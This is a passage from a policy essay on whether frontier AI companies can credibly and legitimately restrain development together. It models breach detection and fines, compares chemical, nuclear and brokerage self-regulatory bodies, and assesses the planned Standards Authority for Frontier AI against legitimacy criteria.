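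For a pact, the time limits may matter more than the limits on access. A six-week review can't detect a training run that begins in week seven. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't seem to have announced anything comparable by early December. Even if they later do, a clean report on one company might not mean the same as a clean report on another. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods.

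### Notice, penalties and exit

An evaluator who discovers a breach still has to tell the other members. METR's doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models became public on 5 November, almost four months later. If those models had broken a pact, that delay would have been short enough to deter cheating for a prize of 5 with *d* at 0.9, but not for a prize of 11. METR got its employee-like access only in October, so future delays should be shorter. But public reports are slow, so a pact could require the evaluator to send every member a short notice within days, naming the company and the clause it seems to have broken and leaving out technical details. The accused company would need a chance to reply, with a deadline to prevent further delay.

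A fine can make up for slow detection. Suppose A must pay B a fine when B catches it. With the original payoffs, A keeps its word if the fine is at least

(2/*d*ᵏ − 4)/(1 − *d*).

With *d* at 0.9, a fine of about 2 is enough if detection takes seven months, but it must be about 31 if detection takes twelve. B loses 3 a month by holding back alone, or 36 over the year, so in this example ordinary compensation would exceed the fine needed. This matters because American courts enforce damages fixed in advance only if they reasonably estimate the loss, and not if they are meant as punishment.

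The fines would have to be enormous in dollar terms. Anthropic expects to go public at a value of more than $2 trillion, 凤凰网 reports, so a fine of 1% of that would be more than $20 billion. The companies could deposit the money with a third party, who would pay it out when the evaluator confirmed a breach. This would be faster than suing and would make the promise more credible from the first day. However, courts don't enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so a company could break an illegal pact and use the law as its defence. Companies that want contractual penalties therefore need legal permission first. Fines imposed by an industry body would have the same problem, but fines set by statute would not.

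Companies won't join a pact they can never leave, but leaving without notice works much like cheating. If B needs three months to restart a large training programme, and A quits and races the same day, A gets 5 a month until B is ready. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the slowest member needs to restart, and the evaluators should stay in place until it ends. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly requires a country that wants to leave to give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. An AI pact would also need a way to release all its members at once if an outside developer were about to overtake them.

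A company can currently drop most of its safety promises by editing a page on its own website. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps it took this autumn, but until it does, the company can reverse them at will.

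## Setting up an industry body

No single company controls an industry body's rules, so a member can no longer drop a promise by editing its own website. But the members pay for the body and usually help to run it. A self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its own industry, can therefore be strict with its members or very forgiving. The chemical, nuclear power and stockbroking industries have each had such a body for decades, with very different results.

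### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's majority owner was an American company, Union Carbide, and the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada. Members had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. They assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to confirm it. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it doesn't seem to have expelled anyone for this in the programme's first decade.

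King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members polluted less, using the toxic releases that plants reported to a federal register for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no sign that membership made these companies improve faster, and some estimates suggest that members improved more slowly than non-members.

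Members may have had harder problems to fix. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to rule this out in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. A company joins with all its plants, so a plant's membership may depend on what its sister plants are like. They used the sister plants to predict membership, then estimated how the predicted part of membership affected each plant's pollution. Membership raised toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The method fails if sister plants affect a plant's pollution in some other way, for example because the company moves its dirtiest production between them. Still, two studies using different methods failed to find the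 reduction that the programme was meant to achieve.

The same two researchers found almost the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas neighbours breathe most of the emissions. An AI body without penalties might similarly help its members prevent theft of their models, which they want to prevent anyway, but do little about risks that fall on everyone else.

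Penalties also affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes. Responsible Care attracted the chemical industry's dirtier companies, but a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted cleaner ones. If a programme never expels anyone, the worst companies can join to benefit from the reputation of the best. The chemical industry began to require certification by outside auditors in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover, so their results apply to the original, unaudited version of Responsible Care.

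### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals' engineers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against all the others.

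INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years to watch the staff at work, usually for about two weeks. Some of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know the job and are hard to fool. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. In the period Rees describes, INPO's president showed each company's grades to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, but outsiders never saw them.

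A bad grade also costs a utility money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only INPO members and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require a plant to carry property insurance, so a utility outside INPO would struggle to keep its reactor running.

Mutual insurance gives rivals a reason to inspect one another. Suppose five AI companies shared the cost of accidents equally, and an accident cost 20 on the scale of the payoff table. A company that raised the chance of an accident by ten percentage points would add 2 to the group's expected losses but pay only 0.4 itself, so it would have a weak incentive to be careful. The other four would pay the remaining 1.6, so they would want to inspect the company and charge it more if they found problems.

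Peer pressure has sometimes failed without government backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees compares the commission to a gorilla in the closet, a threat that INPO rarely needed to use.

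Safety did improve, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. But the commission tightened its own rules over the same period, and no group of American reactors stayed outside INPO for comparison. The evidence that INPO caused the improvement is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. The utilities also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because most were regional monopolies and lost no customers by teaching other utilities to run their reactors better.

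### Brokers: membership by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. As the Cato Institute describes the model, the industry helps write the rules, inspect firms, and discipline or expel offenders, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises.

FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which since 1983 has required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA proposes its rules to the SEC, which must approve most of them before they take effect and can also change existing ones. A firm accused of breaking a rule can contest the charge before a hearing panel, then appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of its revenue the year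 before.

These powers haven't eliminated misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA does at least publish the histories of individual advisers, which allowed outside researchers to measure the problem.

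### Why a threat from the state makes a body stricter

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) explain in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* why a body run for its members tends to be lax, even if those members compete fiercely. In their model, customers hire agents, such as brokers, who might cheat them. Frequent investigations deter cheating, so customers can pay agents little. When investigations are rare, customers have to pay agents more to keep them honest. The agents therefore profit from weak enforcement even when nobody cheats, and the body they control investigates less often than customers would like.

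An industry body has reason to inspect its members more often if the government might step in. Suppose customers want four inspections a year and members, left alone, would choose one. Government inspections are more expensive, so the government would stop at three. If the body inspects once, the government adds two inspections, and members face three anyway, some by officials they can't influence. Members do better if their own body inspects three times and the government stays away. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty conclude that the body does just enough to keep the government from stepping in.

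So a regulator that never intervenes may still have a large effect through the threat of intervening, as the commission behind INPO did for most of the 1980s. But an empty threat changes nothing. If the state would carry out only one inspection, the members' body will also carry out only one. This problem is probably worse for frontier AI than for brokers, because much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers and can't demand a lower price for a riskier product.

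### The Frontier Model Forum

AI already has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, its aims are to advance safety research, promote good practices and share knowledge of the risks with policymakers and academics. To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and contribute to joint projects.

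In the March 2025 agreement, the members promised to share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats to the models or from their misuse, and dangerous capabilities. It focuses on risks to public safety and national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This sharing is useful, and antitrust law probably allows it. But the forum has no known power to inspect members or to punish one that fails to disclose a dangerous capability. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 breach, was not a member, so the agreement did not entitle it to a warning.

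### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for a stronger body began with Hassabis's proposal in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first voluntarily show the body their models up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, Hassabis wanted the law to require every frontier model to pass them before release in the US, according to SiliconANGLE. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his recommendations, Claims Journal reports.

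The federal version then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Both 李 and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, report that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

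The three companies are now going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They don't seem to have announced a launch by 6 December. 李 lists the body's intended tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
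- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spelling out what developers must do to keep their earlier voluntary commitments
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some, but some in the group doubt it has the resources to keep up. Membership is also undecided. The planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, but could include them later if one of their models crosses the Authority's capability threshold. Candidates for the top posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but the group hasn't yet approached everyone on its list.

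One candidate for scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which works inside Anthropic and is due to assess OpenAI. If the Authority accredits auditors, Barnes would need to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

| Feature | FINRA | The Authority, as planned in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Undecided; only the three founders are sure to take part |
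| Approval of rules | By the SEC | Apparently by the body itself |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from the industry | Not announced |
| Inspections | By FINRA's own staff | By outside testers and accredited auditors; its own role undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |
| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Not announced; Hassabis had proposed industry money |

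Stan reports that the three companies modelled the Authority on FINRA, but so far it resembles FINRA mostly in its tasks. FINRA's strictness depends on compulsory membership, an agency above it and the power to ruin a firm by expelling it, and the Authority has none of these. It currently looks most like Responsible Care after the chemical industry added outside auditors. The auditors are an important improvement on the programme that King and Lenox studied, and a later decision on penalties could bring the Authority closer to INPO, which became strict without a law compelling anyone to join. The Authority's founders also share INPO's original motive, because a catastrophe at one frontier developer would probably bring harsh rules for all of them.

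One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, telling The Information, according to 李, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. The Authority's reported tasks give this view some support. Constantin reported in July that Hassabis's body would be able to slow the industry if necessary, but the reported tasks don't include this. As planned, the Authority could support common tests and incident reports, and perhaps release conditions, but it wouldn't control the pace of development.

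### Is the state's threat real?

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's reasoning implies that the Authority will be only as strict as the government would otherwise be. The White House acts mainly through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

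Its first deadlines are milder than that. By 31 December the six signatories of the September accord are to set up internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that these pledges are voluntary and that no date is fixed for the auditors to finish their work. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that when the accord was signed, Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". An industry body would not have to do very much to pre-empt this level of intervention.

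The timing is also awkward, because the companies have to choose their auditors by the end of December, probably before the Authority has accredited any. The accord does cover more companies than the Authority, since Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it too. If the administration wanted a stricter industry body, it could publish its own draft rule, with a target date for putting it into force.

### Choices for the designer

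The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of a FINRA-style body for AI will depend on how it is designed. Thomas (2026) offers the most detailed plan in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, but he assumes that Congress would make membership compulsory and put a government supervisor above the body. A voluntary body can copy some of his proposals but needs substitutes for others.

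Thomas wants the board's independent members to outnumber the industry's by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent ones, which should keep out people the companies find too pliable or too hostile. He would also have the companies elect their representatives instead of giving each company a seat, so that no single company can push rules that suit only itself. This works better with many members than with few. If the five frontier developers elected the industry's seats by simple majority, the three founders could vote together and shut out Meta and SpaceXAI every time. FINRA reserves some seats for small and medium-sized firms, and an AI body could reserve one for developers that didn't found it. That would partly answer the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who said in a blog post quoted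 by The Straits Times that the dispute is about "who writes" the guardrails.

Members can also gain influence by funding the body. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so a staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year before computing power. The companies can easily afford this, since Anthropic alone expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its partnership with Accenture. But if three founders split the bill equally, any of them could threaten to leave and withdraw a third of the budget. Thomas would instead charge the providers of computing power, within limits set by statute. Without a statute, the founders could pay several years' contributions in advance and forfeit the money if they left.

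Unlike FINRA, INPO keeps its findings secret, which encourages plant staff to admit mistakes. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to keep INPO reports from the public. Secrecy worked partly because the insurer acted on INPO's grades and the regulator kept its own inspectors at every plant. An AI body has no such insurer or regulator yet, so if it kept everything secret, nobody outside could tell whether it was strict. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which defends the idea, acknowledges that critics already call self-regulatory organisations opaque and unaccountable. As a compromise, the body could keep breach notices among its members but publish each company's grade after a few months, once the company has had time to fix the problem.

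The threat of expulsion deters a company only if it needs to be a member. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, and a utility outside INPO loses its insurance. An AI company expelled from a voluntary body would suffer some embarrassment but would no longer have to follow the rules. The body therefore has to tie membership to something valuable. Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from developers that meet the body's standards, once CAISI has approved them. Insurers and large customers could set similar conditions, though each should decide separately, because an agreed boycott would raise antitrust problems. The body also needs smaller penalties, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, because if it can only expel members, it will hesitate to punish them, particularly a founder.

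Thomas would let an expelled or penalised company appeal first to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. He would also keep the staff who enforce the rules separate from those who design the tests. He would build the supervisor around CAISI. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas notes that Congress has also used them for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing, which other agencies supervise. Government review can protect members as well as the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the case.

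The Authority has no supervisor, so its members would have to agree in advance on outside arbitrators, at least one of whom understands the tests. They would also have to decide whether a company may release a disputed model during the appeal. A ban on release, with a ruling due within about 30 days, would remove the reward for dragging out the case and limit the delay caused by a mistaken test.

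## Judging who has the right to decide

Outside arbitrators can settle a dispute between an industry body and one of its members, but not whether the body should be making decisions for people who never joined it. If a handful of companies agree on how fast AI may advance, their choice affects patients waiting for new medicines and anyone a rogue model might harm. Most of these people have no say in what the companies do, so even a lawful, well-enforced pact can leave the wrong people in charge.

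### The right to rule and the duty to answer for it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution with this right may make rules for others and penalise those who break them, and people have some reason to comply even with a rule they consider unwise. Legitimacy in this sense is different from popularity, since most of the public might like a pact that had no right to bind them.

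Accountability means having to answer to somebody for how one uses power. Buchanan and Keohane break it into three parts: standards the powerful must meet, information about whether they have met them, and a way for others to penalize them if they haven't.

An institution can have either legitimacy or accountability without the other. The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, gives the example of practising Catholics, who accept the Pope's authority although he isn't accountable to them. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. An AI industry body could easily end up the same way if three founders pay for it and any of them can leave, because it would respond promptly to them and hardly answer to the public at all.

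Black treats private bodies that regulate across borders as the hard case. They usually have no parliamentary committee or national auditor above them, and it is often unclear on whose behalf they act. People also judge them by different standards, with some caring more about fair procedures or the right ends and others about results or representing the public. Adding patients and trade unionists to a board of engineers, for example, would make it more representative but might worsen its results. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, kept changing its membership and procedures, partly to satisfy different critics. By one account that Black cites, it ended up with little legitimacy with anyone.

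### Five questions for any rule-maker

Black explains how regulators win acceptance but deliberately offers no test of when they deserve it. Buchanan and Keohane propose a test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their test, adapted to AI companies and expanded to include Black's concerns about private regulators, consists of five questions.

| Question | A pact among a few companies | A statute passed by Congress |
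|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The members, for themselves only | American voters, through their representatives |
| Does it do more good than any workable alternative? | Perhaps, while no adequate law exists | Perhaps, if it passes in time |
| Can outsiders see the terms and the results? | Only what the members publish | The text and the votes; less of what officials do later |
| Do the people it affects get a hearing? | They have no right to one | Citizens do; foreigners can comment on an agency's draft rules |
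| Can those people remove a rule-maker who fails? | No | American voters can; foreigners and future people can't |

For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has a stronger claim to the right to decide the more of their criteria it meets. It doesn't have to meet them all, and they would excuse some failings if the alternatives were bad enough. But they normally insist that it not persist in violating basic human rights.

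Even members may not have consented freely. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak country's consent to the WTO is truly voluntary, because it would lose so much trade by staying out. A start-up that couldn't find customers without an industry body's approval would be in much the same position.

The answer to the question about benefits depends on the available alternatives, so it can change. A pact has a better claim to the right to decide while no workable law is available. If Congress later passed a good law, the pact could lose that claim even with its terms unchanged.

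On openness, Buchanan and Keohane use the example of a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer should assume something is wrong, and the public may assume the same about an institution that persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it. They accept that some secrecy is useful, for example in negotiations. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings are therefore not enough on their own to fail the openness test, but a pact would fail it if the most informative evidence were always missing.

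Requiring that people be able to remove the decision-makers is stricter than anything Buchanan and Keohane require, since they ask only that people can impose some penalty. A pact also does worst on this test. Dissatisfied subscribers can cancel, but that option isn't available to a farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot.

### A legislature under the same test

Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If Congress decides how much risk from AI is acceptable, the other 96% bear much of that risk without a vote. Buchanan and Keohane consider this a deep flaw in democracy as usually understood, because it expects a government to serve its own public.

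Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would bring Americans $100 billion in benefits and $40 billion in expected harm, and bring everyone else $50 billion in benefits and $150 billion in expected harm. On net, Americans would gain $60 billion and everyone else would lose $100 billion, so the world would be $40 billion worse off. A Congress that represented its voters perfectly would still allow the release, because Americans would gain from it.

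In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's June 2026 proposal that democracies coordinate AI regulation among themselves. Many developing countries are especially exposed, because their hospitals can't absorb a sudden epidemic and their infrastructure has weak defences against cyberattack. Yet Amodei mentions the developing world only once in his essay, as a recipient of benefits. Ryan argues that people who have to follow rules should have some say in them, and wants the most exposed countries to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Involving them would improve on a purely American decision, though it could take years.

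Even American voters have only loose control over how AI is regulated. Congress would probably leave the details of an AI law to an agency, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that voters' influence over officials can become nominal. A voter who disliked an agency's test threshold might have to wait up to six years to vote against a senator who had supported the agency. In *Calling Regulators to Account*, Black (2012) adds that regulators are supposed to be both independent and under political control, which makes it unclear who is responsible for what.

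Future people can't vote, so a statute represents them no better than a pact does. Either could protect them somewhat by favouring choices that they can reverse. They could resume AI development after a pause, but they might not recover from a disaster. The same reasoning counts against very long pauses, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible.

Congress still has a better claim than the companies on authorisation and removal, though only for Americans, who elect its members and can vote them out. Foreigners didn't choose Congress, but that doesn't give the companies any authority, because foreigners didn't choose them either.

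### The case against private rule

When a company releases a model, it decides how much danger other people will live with. A pact concentrates such decisions further. Berkowitz reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories took only nine hours on a Saturday in September to endorse a slower pace. They hardly owed anyone a public hearing for endorsing an idea, but if they had been setting a limit on the pace of development, nine hours would have left no time for one. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

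Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but says it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners, but Karpf argues that examiners are inside banks only because the government requires it, backed by the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same and the money comes from Anthropic's backers, they depend on the people they are checking. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

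METR takes no money from Anthropic, which answers half of this objection. Its evaluators may still leave for better-paid jobs at the company, but a government agency would face the same risk.

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He told a conference in Amsterdam that companies could not go on assessing themselves for another 10 or 20 years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He wants minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody, though not necessarily tests before release. He worries that although AI gives individuals new abilities, it costs so much to build that it concentrates power in a few hands.

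Clegg doesn't share the companies' fears. A month later he called tech leaders' warnings "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg*). His case against self-regulation therefore doesn't depend on expecting a disaster. If anything, people who think the danger is exaggerated have more reason to object when a few companies agree to withhold better products.

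OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and belong to democratic processes. Under its proposal, however, companies would still set the pace, and the government would gain information but little control. A federal agency would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

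### Scores for six kinds of AI governance

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tries to measure how well voluntary commitments compare with public rules. The study asks one question about each of six dimensions:

- Legitimacy: do decision-makers give public reasons that the people they bind could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences?
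- Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Non-domination: can the people affected effectively challenge decisions?
- Subsidiarity: do decisions happen at a level where they work, with room for local choice?
- Resilience: does the arrangement survive if one part fails?

Rost applied these questions to six arrangements and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing, using public documents. The voluntary commitments include the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul pledges of 2024 and the companies' own safety policies. Rost included the nuclear inspectors because people often propose them as a model for AI.

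| Dimension | Sentencing software in US courts | US regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | International nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
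| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four dimensions. Rost notes that companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves. Rost calls the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, but it did no better than a patchwork of state practices on sentencing software. Its legitimacy is only "strained", partly because legislators left private standards bodies to turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications, so even a law passed by a parliament can leave important decisions to people who weren't elected.

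The study is weak evidence about what causes these differences. Rost acknowledges that one person developed the framework, chose the cases and did all the rating. The voluntary commitments also combine the most capable AI with the weakest institutions, so the six cases can't show whether capable AI is harder to govern or the companies wrote weak rules.

The rating for legitimacy is debatable as well. The criterion is whether decision-makers give acceptable public reasons, but the rating is based largely on the lack of democratic authorisation. AI companies publish long explanations of their safety policies, so another rater might have chosen "strained". The study's description of accountability as pure self-reporting is also out of date for Anthropic, now that METR works inside the company. A contract with inspections and penalties would probably score better on accountability. It would gain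 less on legitimacy because the same companies would still write the rules.

### The case for letting companies decide

If Anthropic declines to train a larger model, it isn't ordering anyone to do anything. Customers have no general right to a product that a company hasn't built, and a company doesn't need voters' permission to be careful.

Companies that race are also deciding how much risk the public bears. If they have no right to choose a slow pace for everyone else, it is hard to see why they have the right to choose a fast one. A defender of competition might point out that nobody chooses the pace of a race, since it results from what customers buy, but most of the people at risk aren't customers.

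Companies also know more about their models than anyone else. OpenAI says policymakers have a limited view of how far AI has begun to improve itself. But it also lists things that only the federal government has, such as classified intelligence.

Knowledge matters more for estimating a risk than for deciding whether to accept it. An engineer may be the best person to estimate that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. But the people who might die in the disaster, or from a disease that research could help treat, should decide whether faster medical research justifies that risk.

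People without technical training can answer such questions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted certain genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to review them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards. This process would be difficult to copy for AI, because the residents studied a fairly stable set of experiments, while frontier models might be out of date before a board could report on them.

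Perhaps the best reason to let companies act is that legislatures are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. He notes that within four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Americans elect a new House of Representatives only twice in that time. Two days after Amodei's September essay, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described policymakers around the world as still struggling to find consensus.

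### When holding back becomes governing

The argument that a company isn't ruling over anyone when it holds back is strongest when one company restrains only its own models, and it gets weaker when a pact controls what other people may do or have.

A pact can bind outsiders who never signed it. Under the Equator Principles, which Black discusses, banks that lend for projects such as dams and pipelines require borrowers to meet shared standards for sustainable development. A dam builder who needs the loan has to comply. An AI pact would work the same way if members that sell computing power refused to supply developers that hadn't joined. The members would then be regulating those developers, even if they didn't call it regulation.

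Outsiders may get some protection if the rule-makers need help from a broader institution. The Financial Action Task Force, a small group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, used to blacklist countries that didn't comply. Black reports that it had to stop blacklisting countries when it wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards, because they found the blacklists unacceptable. An AI industry body that needed cooperation from foreign governments might face similar pressure to treat non-members fairly.

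A pact can also determine what the public may have. Customers can go to a rival if one company delays a model, but they have nowhere to go if all five frontier developers delay, even though each company has only declined to build something. In his September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown could mean that other people die before a cure arrives, and their families would be entitled to ask who had decided on it. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and thinks pacing would allow more time for public debate.

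A pact may shut out new competitors even if its members don't intend to. Suppose each model has to pass tests that cost $20 million. Anthropic could easily afford them, but the same expense could use up most of a start-up's funding. The start-up is then bound by a rule it had no part in making, and its potential customers lose an option without knowing it existed.

How much authority companies need depends on what they want to restrain. Black cites the view that ICANN is a legitimate body for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because so few people take part in its decisions. Similarly, AI companies need hardly any public authority to agree on a format for incident reports, but much more to set a speed limit for every model on the market.

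### When legislatures fail to act

If Congress does nothing, companies may have a fallback duty to restrain themselves together. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Being rich while Congress is slow is not enough to give AI companies a duty to protect the world.

A better reason is that the companies are creating the danger. A truck driver whose brakes are failing has to stop even on a road with no speed limit. Because the duty comes from the danger they create, it requires companies to restrain their own development and make a serious effort to get their rivals to do the same, but it gives them no authority to police start-ups or foreign laboratories.

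Companies also have to show that the legislature has left a gap. A pact that breaks the Sherman Act overrides a decision Congress has already made, so its members can't claim to be acting only because Congress hasn't. A pact under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would have a much better claim, because officials would have approved it through a procedure that Congress created.

If the pact is legal, the fallback argument seems convincing under three conditions. The danger must be likely to arrive before legislation does. The companies must have sought a law in good faith, since a company that lobbied to kill a bill can't use the lack of a law as an excuse. And they must be willing to let a later law replace the pact.

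The case is harder if Congress considers a speed limit and votes it down. Each company may still hold back on its own, because Congress hasn't ordered anyone to build anything. But if all five agreed to the limit Congress had just rejected, they would be replacing its judgment with their own and could hardly call the agreement a fallback.

### Law first, or pacts in their own right

The case for putting law first is that any rule about the pace of AI will contain mistakes, and the people who suffer from them should be able to get them corrected. This doesn't depend on legislators being wise, because voters can replace a Congress that slows AI too much or too little, and courts can strike down agency actions that lack legal authority. Under a pact, only the companies can correct the mistake, and they may be profiting from it. On this view, companies may hold back together as an emergency measure,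 provided they publish the terms, listen to the people affected and stop when a law takes over. This position is weakest where the legislature is too slow or where most of the harm would fall on people who can't vote in its elections.

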